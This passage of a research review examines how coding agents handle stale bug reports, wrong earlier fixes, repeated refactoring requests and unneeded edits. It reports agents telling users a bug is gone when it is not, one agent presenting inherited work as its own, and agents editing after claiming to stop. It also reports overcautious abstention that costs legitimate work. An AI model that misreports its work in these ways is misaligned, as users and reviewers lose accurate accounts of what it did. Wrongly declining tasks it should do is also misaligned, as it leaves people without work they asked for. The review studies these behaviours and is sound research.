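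More surprisingly, Sonnet 4.6 checked the commit history in only about half of its runs, even when the fix was in the latest commit. One possible reason is that benchmark builders often treat this check as cheating, since a benchmark repository can contain the commit that fixed the bug, which an agent could copy. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans `git log` and `git show` in its evaluation. Where the harness can't block these commands, an otherwise successful run counts as a failure if the agent used either one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists targeted searches of the history among risky behaviours.

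A careful developer handling a stale report would run the same search of the project's history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) strips the history from its own tasks but calls the search "a perfectly reasonable strategy", and ETH SRI also considers it desirable. If agent developers also penalise history searches during training, they may teach agents to avoid a check that is useful in real projects. None of these papers tests whether that has happened.

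More reasoning did little to increase abstention. Gloaguen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at four levels of reasoning effort, and abstention rose from 61.5% at the lowest level to 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% at the higher ones. They found no significant effect and concluded that the agent needs to know it is allowed to abstain, which more reasoning doesn't provide.

Their statistical test was weak, however, because it checked only whether the four scores rose in order. Four scores in random order will all rise or all fall one time in twelve, so the result could never have reached the usual threshold of one in twenty. A direct comparison of the lowest and highest settings is more informative. The difference is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if the runs are independent. Extra reasoning might therefore help about as much as the developers' tests did, or not at all. It is very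 unlikely to match the 28 points that GPT-5.4 mini gained from the abstain-or-fix prompt.

Longer runs don't guarantee better checking. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 left already-fixed code unchanged most often of the four models, yet it took the fewest steps on ordinary tasks, averaging 10.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 78.5. On one ordinary task, Gemini reached its 250-step limit in all five attempts, repeating the same search commands without editing a file.

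## How instructions shift the error, and why partly fixed code exposes it

A bare bug report doesn't specify whether the agent may close it without changing anything, so Gloaguen and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini three longer prompts on the same already-fixed code. The last two columns of the table come from runs on the ordinary versions of the tasks, where the bug was still present.

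| Prompt | What it adds to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 abstains | GPT-5.4 mini abstains | Sonnet 4.6 fixes real bugs | GPT-5.4 mini fixes real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit | A request to edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce | Steps: reproduce the issue, fix it, check that the reproduction now fails | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
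| Abstain or fix | The same steps, but if the issue is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

The abstain-or-fix prompt cut Sonnet 4.6's unneeded edits from 35% to 19.5% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 39.5% to 11.5%. In the Sorcar harness, it raised GPT-5.3 Codex's abstention rate from 57.6% to 83.5%. Under the same prompt, without the Git history or a prepared environment, Sonnet 4.6 still abstained 72.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 85.0%.

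The added instructions did not hurt ordinary bug fixing. Sonnet 4.6 resolved about the same share of real bugs under all four prompts, and GPT-5.4 mini did slightly better with any added instruction than with none. With the edit prompt, GPT-5.4 mini had its best score on real bugs and its worst on stale reports. The 8-point gain on real bugs is within the margin of error, but it is what we would expect if the prompt simply made the agent more willing to change code, whether or not the code needed it.

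### Why asking for a reproduction was not enough

The reproduce prompt led Sonnet 4.6 to try to trigger the bug before editing in 70.0% of runs, up from 42.5%. The model recognised the existing fix almost as often as under the abstain-or-fix prompt (79.5% versus 81.0%). But it abstained in only 65.5% of runs, compared with 80.5% under abstain-or-fix.

It must therefore have recognised the fix and edited anyway in at least 14% of runs under the reproduce prompt, up from about 9% with the bare report. Telling it to reproduce the bug seems to have helped it notice some fixes it would otherwise have missed, but it still edited the code in those runs, so there was no net gain. These figures depend on the automated judge's labels, which were only roughly accurate.

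Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agent's idea of success matters more than its ability to verify. The wording of the prompt supports this conclusion. After the reproduction step, the next instructions are to fix the issue and "verify the reproduction now fails". On already-fixed code, the reproduction fails from the start. The prompt has no instruction for that case, so an agent that follows the steps literally has to fix something.

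That may be why GPT-5.4 mini abstained less under this prompt than with the bare report. Instructing the agent to reproduce the bug and then decide what to do would isolate the effect of checking, but the experiment didn't include such a prompt.

Agents have similar trouble stopping when a task has become impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents usually saw evidence within a few steps that they could not make further progress without outside help, but rarely acted on it. Giving them a tool for handing over the problem cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. As with stale reports, agents did better once they had an explicit alternative to continuing.

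### Code with a wrong fix already in place

Gloaguen and colleagues tested what agents do when an earlier fix is wrong. They had GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, attempt the tasks and kept 150 patches that failed the tests. They applied each patch before the evaluated agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. The correct response was to change the code.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 wrongly abstains | GPT-5.4 mini wrongly abstains | Sonnet 4.6 resolves the issue | GPT-5.4 mini resolves the issue |
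|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain issue | 70.7% | 77.3% | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Abstain or fix | 81.3% | 93.6% | 6.0% | 2.9% |

Both agents usually left the broken code unchanged, even under the plain-issue prompt. The abstain-or-fix prompt made this error more common, clearly for GPT-5.4 mini and probably for Sonnet 4.6. ETH SRI had seen the same error in the blog version, which used patches from GPT-5.4 nano. Under a similar prompt, Sonnet 4.6 submitted an empty patch in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%.

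These cases are hard even when starting from the original code, where Sonnet 4.6 resolved only 27.3% of them and GPT-5.4 mini 24.4%. But difficulty can't explain the whole drop. Starting from the wrong fix instead cut the number of issues Sonnet 4.6 resolved by about two thirds, from about 41 of the 150 to 13.

An agent can check the code and still wrongly conclude that no change is needed. Suppose a user reports that `parse_date` crashes on blank input and gives an empty string as the example. An earlier patch handles the empty string but not a string of spaces. The agent runs the user's example, sees no crash and reports that the bug is gone. It has followed the abstain-or-fix prompt exactly, but it tested only the empty string when the user had reported a crash on blank input in general.

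### Can the agents tell a good fix from a bad one?

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the abstain-or-fix prompt as trading one failure for another. The paper doesn't compare its two experiments directly, but doing so suggests that the prompt made Sonnet 4.6 edit less often without making it better at choosing when to edit. Sonnet 4.6 edited 35% of the correctly fixed code and 29.3% of the wrongly fixed code under the plain-issue prompt, compared with 19.5% and 18.7% under abstain-or-fix.

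Signal detection theory separates these two things. One number, $d'$, measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case, and another, $c$, measures which way they lean when unsure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, use it to study when agents decline to act in general tool-using tasks such as managing files and booking travel. Their definitions carry over easily. Let $H$ be the share of correctly fixed code on which the agent abstains and $F$ the share of wrongly fixed code on which it abstains. Then

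$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. An agent that cannot distinguish the two kinds of code has a $d'$ of zero. A positive $c$ means that it leans towards editing, and a negative $c$ that it leans towards abstaining. For Sonnet 4.6 under the plain-issue prompt, $z(0.650) \approx 0.385$ and $z(0.707) \approx 0.545$, which gives $d' \approx -0.16$ and $c \approx -0.46$.

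| Model and prompt | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, plain issue | 65.0% | 70.7% | −0.16 | −0.46 |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% | −0.03 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, plain issue | 60.5% | 77.3% | −0.48 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% | −0.32 | −1.36 |

The margin of error on each $d'$ is 0.3 to 0.4, so neither model's discrimination changed measurably with the prompt. However, $c$ did change, as both agents leaned further towards abstaining. They already leaned that way under the plain-issue prompt, which counts against the claim that agents have a general bias towards action.

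The agents were much better at telling fixed code from untouched code. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.0% of the ordinary tasks, which requires editing, so it abstained on at most 28% of them. It abstained on 65.0% of the fixed versions, a gap of at least 37 points. Under the abstain-or-fix prompt, Sonnet's gap was at least 53 points, and GPT-5.4 mini's minimum gap rose from 21 to 54. The prompt therefore probably helped the agents judge whether a fix existed, though they were much worse at judging whether it worked.

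#### What the different samples do to the comparison

The $d'$ values come from comparing different tasks. Sonnet 4.6 failed 56 of the 200 ordinary tasks, but it failed about 109 of the 150 in the wrong-fix experiment when it started from the original code, so at least 53 of those 150 must be outside the 200. A negative $d'$ probably arises because the remaining faults in the harder sample were difficult to find, not because the agent prefers broken code. A comparison on matched tasks might show some ability to discriminate.

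Faulty tests could also inflate the rate of wrongful abstention. If GPT-5 nano's patch was correct but failed one of the overly strict tests that OpenAI's audit found, leaving it alone was the right decision. In the most extreme case, all of the roughly 82 faulty tasks would be among the 150, and Sonnet 4.6 would have been right to abstain on all of them. It would then have wrongly abstained on only 24 of the other 68, or 35%, and would seem reasonably good at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. That is very unlikely, but the true rate could well be some way below 70.7%.

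*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides cleaner evidence by using matched pairs. Ten newer models reviewed pairs of finished implementations, one wrong and one correct, that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Overall, they were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong implementations but rejected 58% of the correct ones.

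So the newer models differed greatly in how strict they were, but barely in how well they told correct implementations from wrong ones. Reviewing code is different from resolving a bug report. A capable agent had also already considered the wrong implementations finished, so their faults were probably subtle, but the same is true of many bad fixes that reach a repository.

Instructions sometimes improve discrimination. Liu and colleagues told three models, in a detailed policy, to verify that a request was consistent and achievable and to decline it if it wasn't. Their tasks came in pairs that differed in a single detail. $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7, $d'$ stayed about the same (1.73 and 1.77) while $c$ fell from 0.01 to −0.65. Opus became more cautious, and its completion rate on tasks it should have done fell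 by 20 percentage points. A restraint prompt seems most useful for a model that acts too readily, and it can make an already well-balanced model worse.

### Agents that accept earlier work

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined unfinished work more thoroughly, with models from the second half of 2026. Three open-weight models first attempted tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve a whole machine. The researchers kept 198 end states in which an agent had declared the work complete but hidden tests still failed. Two people reviewed each one to check that the attempt was coherent and the tests were fair.

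Another agent then received the original request and the code state the previous agent had left, with no hint that anything was wrong. On DeepSWE, the earlier work appeared as uncommitted changes, and the median state already passed 98.4% of the tests. The researchers compared each agent's results with its own results on the same tasks from a clean start, which removes the sampling problem in FixedBench's experiment. The DeepSWE results were as follows.

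| Model | Solved, clean start | Solved, after the failed attempt | Changed a left-out file, clean start | Changed a left-out file, after the failed attempt | Failed runs that ended with exactly the same tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 43.5% | 9.4% | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 45.7% | 8.1% | 88.2% |
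| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 47.9% | 14.6% | 72.0% |

A left-out file is one that the reference solution changes but the first agent didn't. The second agents opened such files in 37.6 to 64.0% of runs, so they often saw the relevant code and still left it alone. From a clean start, the same agents passed 72.8 to 88.4% of the tests that the earlier work failed, so the tests weren't too hard for them. When they inherited that work, they passed only 14.4 to 47.7% of those tests, and in the runs that failed overall they repaired only 10.4 to 20.1%.

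Li and colleagues use the term acceptance bias for when an agent decides what remains to be done from the inherited work, without checking that work against the request. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 tests, though the model had passed all 11 when working from a clean start. It inspected the changes, ran the package's own tests, saw them pass, and submitted without editing a file. Its final message described the package as its own work.

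GPT-6-Sol is a partial exception. In 11 of 30 sampled failures, it identified the fault in the earlier work and tried to repair it, whereas Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most 2 of 30. Its solve rate was still 32 points lower than from a clean start, so noticing a fault did not ensure a successful repair.

Some deference to existing changes is sensible. Uncommitted changes in a repository may be the user's, and discarding them could destroy hours of work. No agent in the DeepSWE runs discarded such changes. But deference doesn't explain why an agent would leave an untouched file unfinished when the request requires a change there.

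The same pattern can appear when an agent returns to its own code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote faulty line-splitting logic in a library for reading patches. When a later request called for similar behaviour, the agent reused that logic without fixing it, and the new task failed for the same reason.

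Acceptance bias predicts too little change and action bias predicts too much, but both can hold if the agent's behaviour depends on whether it notices the earlier work. Li and colleagues describe FixedBench as studying the reverse situation. In SWE-Residual, every agent on DeepSWE inspected the inherited changes, and most then accepted them. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 looked at the commit history in only about half of its runs. It usually abstained if it recognised the fix and edited the code otherwise.

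On this account, the agent believes the bug report until it finds a fix, then assumes the fix is correct. That would also explain why prompting agents to look harder increases both correct and wrongful abstention. This remains a hypothesis because the published traces cover only correctly fixed code, not wrongly fixed code. It also doesn't explain the minority of runs in which Sonnet 4.6 recognised a complete fix and edited the code anyway, which action bias still describes better.

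### Whether the instructions are to blame

*Coding Agents Aren’t Broken. The Instructions Are* bases its argument on the blog version's most striking result, GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 24% to 77% once the prompt allowed it to abstain. Because the model and the code were the same, the post argues, the model must already have had the ability. It compares the model to a junior engineer, who will tend to change something when told to fix a bug but may well answer no when asked whether the code needs a change. The post accepts that better training would help, but recommends adding an evaluation step to the workflow now.

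Vendors' guidance gives this view some support. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a system prompt that includes the phrase "Bias to action" and requires every run to end with either a concrete edit or an explicit blocker and a question, neither of which fits a stale report. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers two opposite passages to paste in, one that makes Claude implement changes by default and one that makes it wait for clear instructions. Both companies evidently treat how readily a model acts as something developers can adjust.

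FixedBench's plain-issue prompt may therefore have been less neutral than it looks, since a harness can add instructions. The paper doesn't give the harnesses' system prompts, so it is unclear whether the Codex runs included OpenAI's wording. If they did, that wording was probably not the main cause of the unnecessary changes, because GPT-5.3 Codex abstained no more often in Sorcar than in OpenAI's own harness.

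ETH SRI had already recommended the abstain-or-fix prompt in their post, but only as a stopgap. They argue that agents should not need a reminder to check whether their work is necessary, because an agent that needs one also needs close human supervision. This overstates the burden a little, since a team can write the instruction once in a configuration file and apply it to every report.

Their stronger argument is that the instruction fails on wrongly fixed code. The post defending better instructions doesn't mention that result, although the study it discusses reports it. The rise from 24% to 77% shows that GPT-5.4 mini could leave working code alone when the prompt allowed it. It doesn't show that the model had identified the code as working, and the 94% rate of empty patches on broken code suggests that it often hadn't.

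Abstain-or-fix still looks like the better option for a team choosing a prompt today. Per 100 correctly fixed reports, it prevents about 15 unneeded edits by Sonnet 4.6 and 28 by GPT-5.4 mini. Per 100 wrongly fixed reports, it adds 11 wrongful abstentions for Sonnet 4.6 and 16 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only 2 or 3 actual fixes are lost, because most of the edits it prevents would have failed anyway. The larger risk is that the agent may say a bug is gone when it isn't, and someone may then close the report. Asking the agent to test every behaviour the report describes, beyond the user's own example, might reduce that risk, but FixedBench didn't test such a prompt.

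## What happens when agents are asked repeatedly to improve or debug correct code

FixedBench gives an agent one bug report and ends when the agent submits a patch, but in ordinary use, people and programs often send an agent back to the same code. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a Claude Code command that does this automatically. Each time Claude tries to stop, a second model checks whether Claude has met a stated goal and, if not, sends it back to work, up to a limit on turns. Each extra round gives the agent another chance to edit code that needs no change. Researchers have studied repeated requests to refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does, and repeated requests to find and fix bugs.

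### Ten requests to refactor clean code

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents ten times in a row to refactor the same code. They used 60 small Java codebases: 50 reference solutions to algorithm problems, each 13 to 229 lines long, and ten top-graded student programs of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines. The agents were Codex, running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

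Another language model played the developer. Its instructions forbade it to say what to change, where, why or how, so it could only ask for more refactoring. The agent kept its conversation history throughout the ten turns. The agents left the code unchanged in 454 of 3,000 turns (15%).

Let $\Delta l_t$ be the number of lines the agent adds, deletes or edits in turn $t$, and $l_0$ the number of lines in the original code. The first-stop turn is

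$$t^* = \min\{t : \Delta l_t = 0\},$$

or 10 if the agent edits in every turn. Churn is the volume of changed lines, measured in multiples of the original code. The churn before and after the first stop is

$$S_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{t^*} \frac{\Delta l_t}{l_0}, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{t=t^*+1}^{10} \frac{\Delta l_t}{l_0}.$$

The researchers also measured how often an agent edited the code in a turn in which it claimed to be stopping. With $D_t = 1$ for a turn that contains such a claim and $D_t = 0$ otherwise, the rate is

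$$S_3 = \frac{\text{number of turns with } D_t = 1 \text{ and } \Delta l_t > 0}{\text{number of turns with } D_t = 1}.$$

Suppose an agent changes 60 lines of a 40-line program in turn 1, 20 lines in turn 2 and none in turn 3, when it says the code is finished. In turn 4 it says so again but changes 10 lines. In turns 5 to 10 it repeats the claim and edits nothing. Then $t^* = 3$, $S_1 = 80/40 = 2$ and $S_2 = 10/40 = 0.25$. The agent said the code was finished in each of eight turns and edited it in one of them, so $S_3 = 12.5\%$.

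On the algorithm problems, the averages were as follows.

| Model | First-stop turn | Churn before first stop | Churn after first stop | Edited despite a stop claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.24 | 9.41× | 6.69× | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.22× | 1.44× | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 9.52× | 0.40× | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Near 10 | 20.52× | Not given | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 30.97× | 0 | 16.0% |

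Opus 4.8 stopped editing earliest but often started again at the next request. Its two churn figures add up to about 16 times the original code, compared with about 10 times for both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 edited in almost every turn but changed much less each time. The turn in which a model first stops editing is therefore a poor measure of restraint by itself.

The multiples look extreme partly because the files are tiny. Adding a 50-line helper class to a 13-line file counts as changing nearly four times the original code. On the student programs, churn before the first stop ranged from 0.47 times the original code for Opus to 0.88 times for GPT-5.4. Even at 0.47 times, Opus changed roughly 650 to 970 lines in a program that had earned a top grade. The Claude models first stopped around turn 7 on these programs, while the GPT models again continued almost to the last turn.

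### How often agents edited after saying they were done

On the student programs, Opus edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it claimed to stop. This figure is less reliable than the others because it covers only ten codebases and claims to stop were identified by keyword. The keywords included requests for a concrete goal, so an agent that made an edit and then invited the user to name a goal could count as contradicting itself. The keyword search also covered the agent's reasoning, where an agent may consider stopping and then find something worth changing.

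Jiang and colleagues tested how well the keyword list identified turns with no edits. It flagged 430 of the 454, with a precision of 0.720, which implies that it also flagged about 167 turns in which the agent did edit. These are the same turns that $S_3$ counts as editing despite a stop claim. Some are surely real contradictions and others are errors in the keyword list, but readers can't separate the two from the published figures.

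The GPT models may have low rates mostly because they rarely said that the code was finished. GPT-5.4 never stopped before turn 10 on the algorithm problems, so whenever it claimed to stop in an earlier turn, it must also have edited. The 16.0% rate makes sense if the researchers averaged over the 50 codebases and counted a run with no stop claims as zero.

### Whether the agents should have refused

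The 85% of turns with edits in this experiment isn't comparable with FixedBench's 35 to 65%, because the developer explicitly asked for more edits and an agent that made them was following instructions. There is usually another reasonable way to structure a program, and a user who asks again is presumably dissatisfied with the last attempt. A stale bug report, by contrast, contains a factual claim about the code, which the agent can check and find false.

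Jiang and colleagues partly accept this. They describe the simulated developer as "deliberately demanding, semi-adversarial" and as a worst case, representing someone who directs an agent without reading the code and can't tell when the code is good enough. Real loops can resemble this, although Anthropic advises developers to give them a checkable goal and a cap on turns. The experiment had no such goal.

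The code had some room for improvement, since complexity, the number of suspicious code patterns and estimated technical debt all fell sharply in the first turn. In later turns these measures barely improved, while the classes became more dependent on one another. The researchers allow for one worthwhile pass, so an agent would ideally first stop at turn 1 or 2.

The agents often undid their own work, which is better evidence against them. For each algorithm problem, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 classes, methods or similar elements that it had added in an earlier turn. GPT-5.4 mini restored 1.32 elements per problem that it had deleted, while the Claude models almost never restored any. These reversals don't help a user who wants cleaner code. All the models also added far more than they removed. Opus added 42.1 elements per algorithm problem and deleted 6.6.

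In 275 of the 454 turns where agents left the code unchanged, they asked for a concrete goal, which is probably a good response to repeated vague requests.

The researchers varied the set-up in three ways to test whether their design had caused the result:

- They ran GPT-5.5 on a binary-search program ten times at each of five levels of reasoning effort. It kept making substantial edits at every level, and higher effort led to more reversals.
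- They replaced the developer's messages with the single word "refactor", and separately with concrete directions in the style of an experienced programmer. The concrete directions increased churn before the first stop.
- They moved to large open-source projects such as Elasticsearch and Spring Boot. Single turns still changed thousands of lines.

Only the effort test addresses the objection directly, and it used one model and one program. An agent that receives concrete directions should edit the code, and a project with hundreds of thousands of lines has plenty to improve. None of the variations told the agent it could leave the code unchanged, a permission that made a large difference in FixedBench. Jiang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, but it could also be ordinary instruction-following, and their experiment doesn't separate the two.

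*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (Peitek, Hess and Apel, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 five times to make 230 well-written Java files more readable. Each request was independent, so the model had no record of its earlier changes. It left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round and 92% in the fifth, and the average file grew from 58 lines of code to over 73. The test results are somewhat reassuring, since the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round in the 154 files whose existing tests the researchers could run. The typical failure was an edge case such as empty input.

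When the prompt emphasised naming, GPT-5.1 renamed things in every round, and renames still affected about a fifth of lines late in the run. Whether repeated editing settles down evidently depends on what the user asks for.

### Fixing bugs without tests or a specification

A request to find bugs has a clearer right answer than a request to refactor, because tests can show whether a program was correct before and after the edit. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) gave models 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not. They told the models that each program might or might not contain bugs. Each model returned a corrected version, which became the input to the next round, and had no record of earlier rounds.

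They compared two edit formats. In the whole-file format, the model wrote out the entire program. In the search/replace format, it either named the single most important bug and supplied a block of text to find and its replacement, or answered "None".

If $C_t$ is the program after round $t$, the repair rate $\alpha$ and the damage rate $\beta$ are

$$\alpha = P(C_{t+1} \text{ correct} \mid C_t \text{ incorrect}), \qquad \beta = P(C_{t+1} \text{ incorrect} \mid C_t \text{ correct}).$$

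Whether a round of fixing helps depends on how much of the code was already correct. If a share $p$ of the programs is correct, one round repairs $\alpha(1-p)$ of the total and damages $\beta p$, so the two cancel out at

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

Above that share, the round breaks more programs than it repairs. In the table below, repair rates come from runs that began with incorrect programs, and damage rates come from runs that began with correct ones. The model always chose its most probable output. The last column is calculated from these rates.

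| Model | Edit format | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Search/replace | 2.3% | 29.3% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search/replace | 0.4% | 42.4% | 1% |

In a set of 100 programs, half of them correct, a round of whole-file editing by Gemini would repair about 5 and break about 8. These are only rough estimates for a single round, because the rates are averages over all the rounds in a run. There was one exception to the general pattern: in runs that began with incorrect programs, Gemini's whole-file edits repaired 10.1% of incorrect versions and damaged only 7.3% of correct ones.

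These results shouldn't be applied to current coding agents. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a lightweight one from 2025. Neither could run tests. The prompt also left out the contest problem, so the models had to guess what each program was meant to compute. A human reviewer would also struggle to find a wrong formula without knowing the right answer.

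### Changes that go round in circles

Some runs never settled on a final version of the code. In one, Gemini decided that the line `q *= l - k + 1` miscalculated the length of part of an e-mail address or similar text, and removed the `+ 1`. In the next round it decided that the new length was wrong and put the `+ 1` back. In explaining the first edit, Gemini had argued for `l - k + 1`, the expression it removed.

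Such a cycle can't end by itself because the model always picks its most probable output and receives only the current code, so the same program always leads to the same edit. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final program is correct depends only on the round in which someone stops the loop.

Cycles were more common and longer with search/replace edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while one limited to a single local change may have to compensate with another later. A record of earlier edits might help a model avoid repeating itself, although in the refactoring experiment GPT-5.4 mini had its full history and still brought back code it had deleted.

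### An internal direction for "buggy code"

Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a signal that controlled its edits. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and kept those for which it gave "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. Call these sets $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{N}$. For each layer $l$ of the network, they took the activations $h_l(C)$, the numbers the layer computes for program $C$, and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

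$$v_l = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{P}} h_l(C) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{N}} h_l(C).$$

The result is a direction in the network's internal space that separates programs the model classifies as buggy from those it classifies as correct. From around layer 19, the separation was almost perfect. The direction was no more similar to the direction for choosing "yes" over "no" than a random one would be, and it also affected a different task, in which the model counted several kinds of problem in a program. This suggests that it did not merely encode the answer the model was about to give.

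To test whether the direction influenced editing, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations at layer 22, replacing $h_l$ with $h_l + \gamma v_l$. With $\gamma = -0.5$, the model stopped editing, which preserved every correct program and left every incorrect one broken. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it made slightly more rounds of edits, but many runs ended early because its edits targeted text that wasn't in the program. In a small demonstration with stronger negative steering, the model labeled a program printing "Hello, Word!" as correct, although it had identified the typo without steering.

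The direction therefore seems to control how readily Qwen edits, without improving its judgment of which programs need editing. In signal detection terms, steering moves $c$, with no sign that it raises $d'$. This is unsurprising because the researchers built the direction from the model's own verdicts, including the wrong ones. The experiment also covers only one small model and does not show how training produced the signal.

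### Newer models, specifications and tests

Models from late 2026 damage correct code far less often when they know what it is supposed to do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) had six of these models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python and Java programs alongside written requirements. When asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs labelled correct, but many of the rejected programs had real defects. After correcting the labels, Farrag put the rate of wrongful rejection at 5.9%, compared with 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict.

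Of the fixes proposed for programs with no known defect, 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run. Multiplying 5.9% by 28.9% suggests that one round of review and repair would break about 1.7% of correct programs. The same models recognised more than 99% of the buggy programs, and 93.1% of the resulting fixes passed the tests. By the earlier formula, a round would fix more programs than it broke unless more than about 98% of them were already correct.

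The difference from Wang-Lin and colleagues' results is very large, but it has at least two causes, newer models and the written requirements, and no experiment has separated their effects. Farrag's programs were also short, and most of their bugs were planted. In a mature project, well over 98% of functions may be correct, so an agent that searches all of them for bugs could still break more functions than it repairs.

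Tests help most when they are also used to determine when to stop. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran each model's program against the tests, returned any error message for up to four rounds of repair, and stopped as soon as the tests passed. All seven models improved, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one benchmark and 16 to 30 on another. This procedure can't damage a program that already passes because it never asks the model to edit one. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports that for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, repeated refinement without such a stopping rule did more harm than good.

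Most of Arimbur's gains came in the first two rounds. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) found a similar limit when GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 guided their own repairs. After two passes, the models mostly made similar changes in the same places, and more reasoning generally didn't help.

Few real requests come with a complete set of tests, so an agent may learn only that something is wrong. After newer agents submitted faulty work, Cuadron and Gupta told them that verification had failed, but not how. The agents repaired a third to a half of the faults in one round, but the rate at which they broke things that had worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

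In that experiment the complaint was always true. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested false complaints, in which someone told the agent that correct work was faulty. According to Farrag's summary, agents damaged verified work across six kinds of task, including coding. A stale bug report puts an agent in much the same position, except that the complaint was true when the user wrote it.

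## Unneeded edits in other kinds of request

Developers also give coding agents real bugs to fix, finished work to review, conventions to follow and questions to answer. An agent with a general tendency to change too much should make unneeded edits in all of these cases. The largest study of the subject looked at tasks that needed a change and found little sign of such a tendency.

### Surplus code in patches that were needed

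Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, analysed 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, 6,728 of them on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test failed without the block, the block was needed.

Suppose `parse_date` crashes on an empty string, and an agent submits a patch with three units:

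| Unit | What it does | Tests after reverting it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns `None` for an empty string | Fail | Needed |
| 2 | Returns `None` for a number, which used to raise an error | Pass | Unneeded, changes behaviour |
| 3 | Renames a local variable | Pass | Unneeded, no effect |

Let $n_i = 1$ if unit $i$ is needed and $0$ if it isn't. The necessity of a patch with $m$ code units is

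$$N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i,$$

which is 1/3 here. On SWE-bench Verified the agents' patches averaged 0.887, so about 11% of the code units in a typical patch were unneeded. Pooling the units from all the patches gives a higher figure, about 26%, because large patches contain most of the surplus and a patch with a single code unit counts as fully needed by definition.

The developers' own patches for the same tasks averaged 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers had, four showed no clear difference, and three (Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash) left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were about equal, at 0.797 and 0.785 respectively.

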